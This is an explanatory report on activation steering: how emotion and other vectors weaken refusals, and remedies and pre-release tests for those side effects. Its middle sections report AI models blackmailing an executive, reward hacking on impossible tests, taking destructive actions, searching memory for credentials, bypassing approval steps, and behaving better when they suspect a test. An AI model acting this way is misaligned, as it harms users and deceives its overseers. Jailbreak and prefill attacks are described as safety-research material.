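This matters more when a company lets customers steer a model that it hosts. Some companies already have. Gray Swan's *Announcing RepE Chat* introduced a free public demo in which users could apply ready-made controls, for concepts such as truthfulness, to a Llama model. A provider that would never offer a control labelled "refusal" might see no harm in one labelled "energy" or "cheerfulness". A customer could misuse such a control deliberately, or weaken the model's safeguards by accident while trying to make an assistant livelier.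 On Qwen3-14B, raising arousal lowered refusal by 22.5 points and produced almost no garbled output, so users might not notice the change. These experiments used research models and didn't test a commercial control, so the size of the risk in a real product is unknown.

A user who can only write prompts has much less control because they can't choose a direction or a strength. The emotional wording tested in these experiments also mostly hinders attackers. In Miao and colleagues' tests, distress didn't consistently change how models handled harmful requests. Llama complied with none of them, with or without distress, and Qwen's compliance fell from 1.56% to 0.52%, a difference of one or two requests.

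Emotional prompts may still be harmful in other cases. Miao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which persuasive framing or stress-inducing text made models comply with more harmful requests. Persuasive prompts contain reasons as well as emotional language, which may be why they work when a bare statement of distress doesn't. The controlled experiments also covered only negative emotions, although the steering results suggest that pleasant, high-arousal wording would be more likely to weaken refusal. Testing this would require the same paired design, with a judge that counts harmful answers and not just missing refusals.

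## Emotion steering in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In April 2026, Anthropic researchers published a study of how emotion steering changed the actions of a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The emotion experiments on small open models mostly measured what a model refused or agreed with. Adding a "desperate" vector made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to blackmail someone and to cheat on programming tasks, while adding a "calm" vector made it less likely to do either. But calm also seems to be associated with flattery, and in a later Claude model similar emotions made destructive mistakes more common.

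### Vectors for 171 emotions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they had Sonnet 4.5 write 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in all.

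They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations in each one from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is then

v = (mean activation for that emotion's stories) − (mean activation across all the emotions)

The subtraction removes whatever the emotions have in common. Such a shared component may be why even joy and excitement raised refusals in Llama. If so, Anthropic's vectors should lack that side effect. The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text, because these sometimes changed the readings for reasons unrelated to emotion.

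To check that the vectors track meaning and not just emotional words, the researchers changed only one number in a prompt, the dose of Tylenol a user says they took for back pain. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, activation along the "afraid" vector went up and activation along the "calm" vector went down.

The researchers first tested how steering affects the model's preferences. The model chose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then added an emotion vector to the model's activations on the words describing half of the activities, at a strength of 0.5, meaning half the average activation length at each steered layer. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Under the usual Elo formula, the model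 would choose an activity that gained 212 points about 77% of the time over one it had previously rated equally.

That is a large shift between similar options, but it is too small to make harmful work attractive. Helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583 and formatting data into spreadsheets scored 1,374, so an average gain would close only about a quarter of the gap between them.

### Functional emotions

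Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model has "functional emotions". They use this term for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion, and that come from internal representations of the emotion concept. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

The researchers trace these representations to training. A model that learns to predict human writing needs a way to represent desperation, because desperate characters make different choices from calm ones. Later training teaches the model to play an assistant, and the model can use the same representations in that role.

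The representations are also shorter-lived than a mood. They track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point. While the model writes a story, they follow the character's emotions, and they may return to the assistant's afterwards. The researchers found no persistent activity that encodes the assistant's emotional state, although the model can access earlier emotions through attention.

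Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, objects that emotions in people and animals reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's representations alter its output without doing so. The objection concerns what to call the vectors and doesn't affect the evidence that adding them changes what the model does.

### Blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes two tests of harmful behaviour. In the first, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Anthropic ran this test on an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, which used blackmail 22% of the time across similar scenarios. The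 released model rarely does so.

The second test uses programming tasks whose requirements the model can't meet honestly. In one, it had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its correct solution was too slow, so it exploited a mathematical property that all the test lists shared. The new version passed the tests but wouldn't work for all lists, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

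| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Add "desperate" | Rose from 22% | Rose, in some cases with no visible emotion |
| Add "calm" | Fell from 22% | Fell |
| Subtract "calm" | Especially extreme responses | Rose, with emotional outbursts |
| Add moderate "anger" | Rose | – |
| Add strong "anger" | The model told the whole company about the affair | – |
| Subtract "nervous" | Rose | – |

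Turning up the "desperate" vector reportedly took the reward-hacking rate from about 5% to about 70%.

When steered strongly toward anger, the model gave up the leverage it needed to blackmail the executive. A developer who counted only blackmail could have recorded this as an improvement, even though the executive was probably no better off.

Subtracting an unpleasant emotion can also make a model less safe. Desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant, high-arousal emotions, but adding desperation and subtracting nervousness both increased blackmail. Anthropic suggests that subtracting nervousness emboldened the model by removing its hesitation. An emotion's valence and arousal are therefore poor predictors of what steering with it will do.

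When the researchers steered the model away from calm, its cheating was easy to spot. It wrote in capital letters, asked itself whether it was supposed to cheat, and celebrated when the tests passed. Steering it toward desperation increased cheating just as much, but in some cases its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, with no visible agitation.

The researchers induced that desperation artificially, so the result doesn't prove that desperation arising from the model's own processing would be equally hidden. In the unsteered example, however, activation along the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the shortcut passed. Anthropic proposes watching for such spikes as an early warning. It also advises against training models to hide emotional expression, since the underlying representations might remain.

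### Less flattery, harsher replies

Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion vectors also influence sycophancy. According to *The Geometry of Yes*, the vectors they linked to flattery were for pleasant emotions, including "loving", "happy" and "calm". Suppressing these vectors made the model less sycophantic but harsher.

A model can stop flattering people by giving them accurate criticism or by being unpleasant, and a sycophancy score alone may not distinguish the two. Without also measuring harshness, the steering would have looked like a complete success.

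The finding also means that adding calm has a drawback that the blackmail and programming tests don't measure. If adding calm reduces cheating but increases flattery, a developer can't use that one vector to improve both. Lowering valence made Llama refuse far more harmless requests. Anthropic's summary gives no refusal rates under emotion steering, so it is uncertain whether Claude would do the same.

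Reducing flattery may also increase harshness without steering. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy fell markedly compared with Sonnet 4.6, while "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show that one change caused the other, but it suggests that training may keep the increase in harshness small.

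### The replication in Gemma 4 31B

*Gemotions*, an independent project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, repeated much of the work with Google's open model Gemma 4 31B. It used the same 171 emotions, with 1,000 stories for each, but a different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, wrote the stories. Of the steering experiments, it repeated only the blackmail scenario, running 100 trials per condition and steering at a single layer (the 40th of 60) with a coefficient of 0.05.

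| Steering | Blackmail in 100 trials | Change in points, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract "calm" | 91 | +5 (−4 to +14) |
| Add "desperate" | 89 | +3 (−6 to +12) |
| None | 86 | – |
| Add "calm" | 82 | −4 (−14 to +6) |

*Gemotions* gives no intervals. The intervals in the table assume that the trials are independent, and all three include zero. The largest of the six possible differences, between 82 and 91, has an interval from just below 0 to about 18 points. The four conditions came out in the predicted order, but that would happen about one time in twelve even if steering had no effect.

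*Gemotions* nevertheless concludes that the nine-point spread demonstrates a causal influence, and attributes the small effect to the high baseline. The baseline does leave little room for desperation to increase blackmail, but it doesn't explain why calm lowered the rate by only four points when it could have lowered it by as much as 86.

The steering may have been too weak, or the compressed 4-bit version of the model may have responded differently. Either way, the experiment was too small, because reliably detecting a true rise from 86% to 91% would take roughly 630 trials per condition.

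The project is better evidence about how the emotion vectors are arranged. As in Claude, the main axis of variation in Gemma ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and near-synonyms such as "afraid" and "scared" had almost identical vectors. The second axis was less similar, roughly matching arousal in Claude but separating spiteful and stubborn emotions from serene and nostalgic ones in Gemma. So the geometry partly carries over to another model family, but the project doesn't establish that the effects on behaviour do.

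### Calm and destructive actions in Mythos Preview

Anthropic also tested emotion vectors on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and found that steering toward pleasant emotions had harmful effects. The tests, described in that model's system card, covered destructive actions during programming work, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete or changing a live database in response to a diagnostic question. The researchers cut off real transcripts from inside the company just before the destructive action, then had the model continue them with and without steering. They used an earlier version of the model in which the problem was more pronounced.

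Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering toward frustration or paranoia had the opposite effects. In unsteered transcripts, pleasant emotions were also more active before a destructive action than before a harmless pause for thought.

*Section 4b*, an online summary of the card, estimates from Anthropic's chart that the model took about 4% more destructive actions with pleasant emotions and 5–6% fewer with unpleasant ones. The chart compares adding a vector with subtracting it, so the change from the unsteered model may be smaller.

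This seems to conflict with the result in Sonnet 4.5, where adding calm reduced cheating. The harms probably arise in different ways. In the blackmail and programming tests, the model reasoned about the pressure it was under and then chose a bad option. Calm might ease that pressure. In the destructive cases, the model tended to push past an obstacle without stopping to consider the risk, and Anthropic found that deliberation generally made such actions less likely. Calm might remove a useful pause there. Differences between the vectors are a less likely explanation, since "calm", "peaceful" and "relaxed" all fall in the same small cluster in Gemma.

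That would also answer part of Goldenberg's objection, because a change in how long a model deliberates seems similar to a change in how fast it decides. But the tests used different models as well as different tasks. Running both sets of tasks on one model, with the same vectors, would separate the two explanations.

Like vectors for frustration and paranoia, vectors for traits such as "cautious" and "analytical" increased deliberation and reduced destructive actions. The card doesn't report whether they also made the model slower or led it to complete less work.

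The same card describes a case in which the side effect depended on the direction of steering. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have. Strengthening an SAE feature for "unsafe and risky code" stopped the search because the model called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Weakening the feature also stopped the search, but the model then carried on with the task by ordinary means. A developer who measured only the credential search would have missed this difference.

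In other settings, moderately strengthening such features made the bad behaviour more common, and refusals became dominant only at higher strengths. Anthropic's explanation is that the features represent both the forbidden action and disapproval of it, and that the disapproval has the larger effect when the features are strong enough.

### Suppressing an emotion in a deployed model

Subtracting the "desperate" vector from Claude in every conversation would do little to reduce blackmail, since the released Sonnet 4.5 already rarely blackmails anyone in these tests. Reducing reward hacking would be more useful, because programmers do give models tasks that turn out to be impossible. But any losses would affect ordinary conversations too.

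Anthropic's summary doesn't report benchmark accuracy, refusal rates or resistance to jailbreaks with the emotion vectors added or removed. This omission matters because emotion steering changed refusal behavior in Llama.

Subtracting the "afraid" vector could also make the model respond less urgently to an overdose, if the model uses the vector's activity to judge how urgent its answer should be. The emotion vectors track other people's situations as well as the assistant's role, and "afraid" becomes more active when a user reports a dangerous dose of Tylenol. Rerunning the Tylenol prompts with the vector subtracted and having doctors rate the answers could test this.

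### Steering against awareness of being tested

Anthropic's other system cards also describe steering, nearly always as a way to evaluate a model rather than to change what customers receive. The possible exception is the hidden safeguard that Anthropic withdrew from Fable 5.

The evaluations mostly address a different problem, which is that a model may behave well because it suspects a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was the company's first to use interpretability tools. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for concepts such as fake or suspicious content grew stronger during training and were active when the model read emails designed to prompt blackmail. Suppressing those features made the model mention being tested much less often and, in some cases, misbehave more. On one set of tests, misbehaviour reportedly rose from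 zero to about 8%. Suspicion may therefore partly explain why the released model so rarely blackmails anyone in tests.

In Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed three vectors related to being tested or watched. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately but stayed below the rates for the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Cooperation with people trying to misuse the model rose the most. The effects were smaller for control vectors, which Anthropic made from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

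The results for Mythos 5 are harder to interpret. Anthropic used a steering strength of 0.01 instead of the earlier 0.1 to keep the loss of output quality negligible. Of the three vectors, only the one for behaving differently when unobserved clearly both reduced talk of being tested and increased misaligned behaviour. The largest increases were in accepting authorisation the model couldn't verify and in bypassing steps that needed approval. But some control vectors changed overall misaligned behaviour by a comparable amount, so part of the increase may come from steering itself and not from the model being less suspicious that it was being tested.

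Another of the three vectors may be entangled with friendliness. It came from contrasting a simulated test with an ordinary conversation. Anthropic's internal experiments supported an outside finding that steering with it can make the model more conversational. A friendlier model might go along with more requests whether or not it suspected a test.

Where steering had its largest effects on Mythos 5, the model often identified a problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway or left the problem out of its final answer. Requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons were an exception, with harmful behaviour staying close to zero for every vector, including the controls.

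Anthropic also steered a version of Mythos 5 against awareness of being graded during programming tasks. The model then less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct, or announced that it had followed instructions, all of which graders seem to reward. Its training reward for behaviour also fell. Most of the change was in how the model presented its work, but Anthropic did not quantify other effects, so it is unclear whether the code itself got worse.

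## Methods for limiting the side effects

In Anthropic's tests on Mythos 5, even some control vectors made from sentences unrelated to safety changed how often the model misbehaved. A developer who wants to release a steered model needs to keep such changes small. Researchers have tried altering the vector, applying it to fewer inputs, and training the model to tolerate it. Most of their tests used vectors meant to make a model refuse more, so the results are weaker evidence about steering for other purposes, such as producing JSON output or reducing needless refusals.

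### Subtracting the refusal component

A developer can remove a vector's overlap with the refusal direction r, as the Munich researchers did with their trait vectors:

v′ = v − (v·r)r

In an invented model whose activations have only three numbers, let r = (1, 0, 0) and v = (−0.40, −0.50, 0.77). Then v·r is −0.40, and v′ is (0, −0.50, 0.77). As in the refusal-margin example, a disguised harmful request scores 1.0, and steering with v at a coefficient of 4 lowers the score to −0.6, so the model answers. Steering with v′ leaves the score at 1.0, so the model still refuses.

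This works only if r is exactly the direction the model uses. Suppose r is a good estimate, but the model computes its score with w = (0.8, 0.6, 0), which has a cosine of 0.8 with r. The disguised request again starts with a score of 1.0. Steering with v now lowers the score by 2.48, and steering with v′ lowers it by 1.2, to −0.2. The subtraction removes about half the damage, but the model still answers the request. A similar mismatch may explain why the Munich researchers' subtraction left most of the side effect in place.

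Later layers can cause the same failure even when r is exactly right at the steered layer. If a later layer adds 60% of the second number to the first, v′ again lowers the refusal score by 1.2. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, measured how far real vectors turn. They added vectors for concepts such as "London" at layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, and compared the resulting change in later layers with the direction their model had learnt to use for reporting that it had been steered. The cosine between the two rose steadily from about 0.2 to about 0.75 by the last layer. A vector's direction where it enters the model can therefore be a poor guide to its direction later, although the experiment doesn't show that vectors turn towards or away from refusal.

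Developers usually estimate the refusal direction r from plain harmful and harmless requests, but a model may recognise a disguised request by other features, which the adjusted steering vector v′ can still weaken. This could partly explain why partial orthogonalisation preserved refusals of direct requests but not resistance to jailbreaks.

Subtraction also doesn't suit a vector whose purpose is to reduce refusals. Xiong and colleagues made their compliance vector by reversing a refusal vector, so removing the refusal component could remove most of what makes it work. Partial orthogonalisation allows a compromise. If f is the direction for over-refusal and t is the direction for genuine refusal, with length one, the developer uses

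f − λ(t·f)t

and chooses λ to set how much of the shared part to remove.

### Building the vector with safety examples

Xiong and colleagues tried to avoid the problem when making the vector. They built STEER-BIND from 50 harmless instructions, each paired with a compliant answer, and 50 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal. They took the main direction of variation in the activations, as they had for ordinary compliance steering. They tested STEER-BIND only on Llama-3-8B.

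| Measure | Unsteered | Compliance steering | STEER-BIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Attack success, direct HarmBench requests | 4% | 36% | 5% |
| Attack success under CoP | 73% | 93% | 76% |

STEER-BIND avoided nearly all the harm, and the small rises that remain could be due to chance. But it also did almost nothing useful, reducing refusals of harmless prompts only from two in 100 to one. A vector too weak to have any effect would produce much the same results, so the test can't show whether the vector separates harmless requests from harmful ones or barely steers the model.

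Gemma-7B would have been a better choice, because its refusal rate on harmless prompts was much higher before steering. If STEER-BIND cut that rate to a few percent without raising attack success, that would be clear evidence that the method works.

Goyal and Daumé found that refusal examples did little to preserve jailbreak resistance. They consider adding jailbreak texts to the examples but warn that the resulting vectors may not withstand new attacks.

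### Steering only some inputs

Conditional steering checks the input before adding the vector. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2025), Lee, Padhi and colleagues introduced a method called CAST, which compares the activation h with a stored pattern c and steers only if the two are similar enough:

h′ = h + αv if the similarity of h and c exceeds a threshold; otherwise h′ = h

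When the condition misclassifies a request, the harm depends on what the vector does. If a developer uses CAST to add refusal to suspicious requests, the unsteered model handles any attack the condition misses, just as it would have without CAST. If the developer instead steers towards compliance whenever a request looks harmless, a disguised attack reaches a model that is more compliant than usual. A condition such as "the user asked for JSON" doesn't protect against attacks either, because attackers can also ask for JSON.

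In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) tested conditional steering towards refusal on Llama-2-7B. They measured general helpfulness with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores the model's responses in 80 conversations on subjects such as math and coding. Steering every request lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.53 to 6.05. When they steered only the requests that Llama Guard 2 flagged as unsafe, the score returned to 6.53, because it flagged none of the MT-Bench requests.

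Steering only the flagged requests also reduced the protection. Steering every request had lowered the jailbreak success rate only from 20.3% to 19.3%, and with the classifier the rate was 20.0%. Llama Guard 2 flagged 70% of the test prompts. The rest, some of which were not clearly harmful, went to the unsteered model. Running a second model of this size also roughly doubles the memory needed. A simple classifier on the model's own activations needs almost no extra memory, but it classified only 80% of the MT-Bench requests as safe.

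Conditions can also wrongly trigger steering on a whole category of harmless inputs. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran CAST on three models as a comparison for their own method, and all three scored 0% on two sets of math problems. They think CAST misclassified the problems as malicious prompts and made the models refuse. The models still answered 76–94% of the safe XSTest prompts, so a standard over-refusal test would not have revealed this failure. Scores of zero on every model suggest the condition was badly calibrated, and Lee and colleagues' own settings might have worked better.

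#### Null-space constraints

AlphaSteer doesn't need a threshold. It replaces the constant vector with one that a matrix Δ calculates from the activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues construct Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector r for harmful ones. Suppose activations have three numbers, and the third is always zero for harmless prompts. The directions that harmless prompts never use are called the null space, which here is just the third number. The method works in two steps:

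1. A projection P deletes everything outside the null space. A harmless activation (5, 2, 0) becomes (0, 0, 0), while a harmful one (5, 2, 2) becomes (0, 0, 2).
2. A second matrix, fitted by least squares, turns what is left into r. From (0, 0, 2) it produces r, and from (0, 0, 0) it can only produce zero.

Multiplying the two matrices gives Δ. Real activations vary at least slightly in most directions, so Sheng and colleagues treat the directions in which harmless prompts vary least as if they had no variation. The method therefore still steers harmless prompts very slightly.

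They tested the method against seven kinds of jailbreak, each applied to 100 harmful questions. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. For the orthogonalised vector, they used Wang and colleagues' method to strengthen refusal, subtracting the part associated with over-refusal. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the steered model's answers to the unsteered model's.

| Steering | Jailbreaks blocked | Safe XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
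|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 97.2% | 50.0% | 96% |
| Constant refusal vector | 100% | 71.6% | 4.5% | 1% |
| Orthogonalised vector | 80.3% | 72.0% | 27.8% | 66% |
| CAST | 67.3% | 93.6% | 26.9% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 48.1% | 95% |

AlphaSteer blocked nearly as many jailbreaks as the constant vector, and the model kept almost all of its ability. Results were similar on Gemma-2-9B, where it blocked 98% of jailbreaks, and on Llama-3.1-8B, where it blocked 92%. These are the best results of any remedy discussed here.

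AlphaSteer's null-space constraint protects only harmless prompts that resemble the sample used to build the projection matrix P. AlphaSteer also can't stop a harmful request whose activation lies entirely in the directions that harmless prompts use, because the projection leaves nothing to turn into the refusal vector r. On Llama, it blocked only 63% of attacks that hide the request in a cipher, while the constant vector blocked all of them. Some of those requests may have had too small a component in the null space. Goyal and Daumé's warning about new attacks applies to AlphaSteer, which they list among the methods tuned on jailbreak queries.

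*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that its method, which scales the steering separately for each token, balanced safety and MMLU accuracy better than AlphaSteer on all three models tested. AlphaSteer did worst on Qwen2.5-7B, the model in the table above. Each team found its own method better, so an independent comparison would be more informative than either result. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well AlphaSteer works on larger models or on reasoning models.

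A developer with a JSON vector would need to reverse the constraint, so that steering acts on harmless requests and vanishes on harmful ones. The same mathematics allows this, but the AlphaSteer experiments covered only refusal vectors. The reversed constraint would probably be least reliable on disguised harmful requests, because the more an activation resembles a harmless one, the more of the JSON vector it would receive.

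### Training the model to tolerate steering

Stickland and colleagues left the vector alone and changed the model. Their method, KL-then-steer, fine-tunes a model so that its answers to ordinary questions stay the same when someone steers it. The training minimises the KL divergence between the steered model's predictions and the original model's, averaged over many steering vectors:

average over v of D(steered model with v ‖ original model)

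In one study, researchers steered a model during training. For each training step, they picked a concept such as crime or anger, built a vector by contrasting that concept with harmless ones such as tennis, and gave the vector a random strength and sign. They left one batch in eight unsteered, which helped preserve the model's ordinary performance. Training on 200,000 conversations took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

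Stickland and colleagues train the model to ignore steering on ordinary questions. They argue that steering still works on jailbreaks because the model learns to ignore it only on inputs like the training questions.

The next table compares the original Llama-2-7B with the trained version. Negative coefficients strengthen refusal. In the prefill attack, the attacker supplies the start of the model's answer.

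| Model | Coefficient | Jailbreak success | Prefill success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | −0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| KL-then-steer | −0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

The training itself did no visible harm, since the model's scores without steering barely changed. With steering at −0.5, the training reduced the loss in helpfulness from about half a point to 0.2. At −0.75, however, the trained model still lost almost a point and a half, and prefill attacks worked three times out of four.

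According to the paper's summary, its best method prevents 44% of jailbreaks. In the main results table, however, the jailbreak rate falls by only about a third, from 20.3% to 13.5%. The method combines steering with ordinary safety fine-tuning, which reached 14.3% by itself, so steering contributed very little.

KL-then-steer did better against sycophancy. Stickland and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a randomly chosen answer. With steering at −1, the original model picked the suggested answer 41% of the time, down from 71%, and the model trained with KL-then-steer picked it 35% of the time, down from 68%. The trained model also answered more questions correctly (41%, compared with 37%), and its MT-Bench score was almost unchanged at 6.61. Its training had not included sycophancy vectors, so its tolerance of steering extended to a kind it had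 not been trained on.

These sycophancy tests did not measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The training preserves answers to ordinary questions, but this does not guarantee that a model steered against sycophancy will keep refusing. The developer could address the problem more directly by adding harmful requests to the training questions, so that the steered model learns to reproduce the original model's refusals. The developer would also have to include disguised requests, and attackers could still find disguises that the training had missed.

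### Keeping activations within their normal range

Activation capping intervenes only when an activation leaves its normal range. The 2026 *Assistant Axis* work applies it along a direction that separates a model's usual assistant persona from other characters it can play, to keep the model from drifting out of that persona. If u is such a direction, with length one, and τ is the lowest normal value, then

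h′ = h + max(0, τ − u·h)u

With τ = 2, capping leaves an activation that scores 3 unchanged and raises one that scores 0.5 to 2. Xiong and colleagues' JSON formula moves every activation to the same target value, even those already above it. Capping should therefore disturb ordinary conversations less than adding a constant vector does, as long as the developer has measured the normal range on a wide enough variety of conversations.

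A cap can't prevent harm that occurs inside the normal range. For example, a model that gives dangerous instructions in its usual helpful manner may never exceed the cap. The model might also exceed the cap during a legitimate but unusual task, such as writing dialogue for a villain, and the correction could make the writing blander.

A simple floor on activation along the refusal direction would be a poor defence against the side effects of other steering vectors. Harmless requests normally score low on this direction and harmful ones score high. A floor high enough to protect refusals of harmful requests would therefore make the model refuse harmless ones too, unless the developer applied it only under certain conditions.

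### A remedy that weakened refusal

A model that could detect steering of its own activations might be able to report or resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models to detect steering, using vectors for 500 concepts. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it had not been trained on, with no false positives.

Detecting the steering did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of the models towards a particular wrong answer on factual questions. All five gave that answer more often after the training than before it, with Gemma 2 9B rising from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

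The training also weakened safeguards when the model was not being steered. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1 of 100 harmful requests before the training and 23 after it. When the researchers added a compliance vector at the highest strength, the original model complied with 19 and the trained model with 55. They counted compliance by matching phrases, which is imperfect, but this method would have to fail very often to produce a gap this large.

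Gemma's general ability also fell, from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K. Scaling the trained changes down to 70% of their size brought GSM8K accuracy back up to 66.5%, but detection dropped to 77%. Half the training data was ordinary instructions meant to preserve the model's existing behaviour, but this was evidently not enough. KL-then-steer trained the model directly on the original model's predictions and left unsteered jailbreak success almost unchanged, so its approach may be a better way to preserve refusals.

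The detector also misses some vectors. It detected those that pointed in roughly the same direction as its training vectors, which were differences of means. When the researchers calculated concept vectors by principal component analysis instead, Gemma detected only 1% of them. Xiong and colleagues used a form of that analysis to make their compliance vector, so a detector of this kind might miss it.

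### Testing a steered model before release

None of these remedies is reliable enough to replace testing. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing a steering vector as developers test a software patch, before release and again after every change. The table lists the parts of such a test, each with a failure from earlier experiments that it would have caught.

| Test | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
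| Run the same prompts and judges with and without steering | Blaming or crediting the vector for something else. In Tang and colleagues' audit, attack success was high after training on hallucination data even without steering. |
| Try several coefficients, including some above the planned one | A sudden drop in accuracy just beyond the tested range, as in Claude 3 Sonnet. |
| Use several sets of harmful requests | A change that one benchmark misses. HarmBench showed no harm from sycophancy steering on the larger Qwen, but XSTest did. |
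| Include harmless requests that look dangerous | Safety gained by refusing too much, as when O'Brien and colleagues clamped Phi-3 Mini's refusal feature. |
| Add fixed jailbreak texts | Damage hidden behind good results on direct requests, the main finding of Goyal and Daumé's over-refusal experiments. |
| Run adaptive attacks against the steered model | Weaknesses that appear mainly when the attacker can keep trying, as with compliance steering on GPT-OSS-20B. |
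| Test written reasoning and the product's real tasks | Losses that safety tests and multiple-choice questions miss, such as CAST's score of zero on math. |
| Score the same answers with two judges and read a sample | Errors in the scoring, such as those behind the two judges' conflicting refusal rates for Llama-3-8B. |

Developers should repeat the test when they change the vector, even slightly. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding refusal examples made Goyal and Daumé's supervised vector increase over-refusal on one benchmark instead of reducing it. Changing the layer matters because it changes how many later layers can transform the vector. The layer that produced the most valid JSON in Xiong and colleagues' search was the 6th on Llama-3-8B and the 16th on Llama-2-7B, so developers can't assume a setting will transfer between models. Stronger steering can make the model answer disguised requests it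 used to refuse, as in the refusal-margin example. Developers should also retest after updating the model's weights, because they computed the vector from the old model's activations.

The number of requests limits what the test can detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 5% to 10%, a developer needs about 430 requests in each condition, if the two sets of answers are independent. A test with 50 or 100 requests can reveal a large drop in refusals but will often miss a doubling of a low attack success rate. Developers should decide how large a rise they would accept before they run the test, so that they aren't tempted to change the limit after a disappointing result.

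Two extra comparisons would help a developer decide what to do about a failure. The first is steering with random vectors of the same length, which shows how much harm comes from disturbing the model at all. If they do as much damage as the chosen vector, subtracting a refusal direction is unlikely to help, and the developer should try weaker steering. The second is giving the unsteered model a suitable prompt, which shows whether steering is needed. If asking for JSON works nearly as well as steering and leaves refusals intact, the developer can drop the vector.

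Xiong and colleagues also suggest checking truthfulness, bias, privacy, confidence, and whether the model starts to prioritize formatting instructions over safety rules. Running every check at every setting would take a lot of computing. A developer could use direct requests and short benchmarks to narrow down the coefficients, then run the slower adaptive attacks on the planned setting and one stronger setting.

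Developers who use more than one vector in a product need to test the vectors together, because each can pass its own test while the combination fails. Suppose a disguised request has a refusal margin of 1.0, and a JSON vector and a politeness vector each lower it by 0.6. The model still refuses with either vector alone, because the margin is 0.4, but it answers with both, because the margin falls to −0.2.
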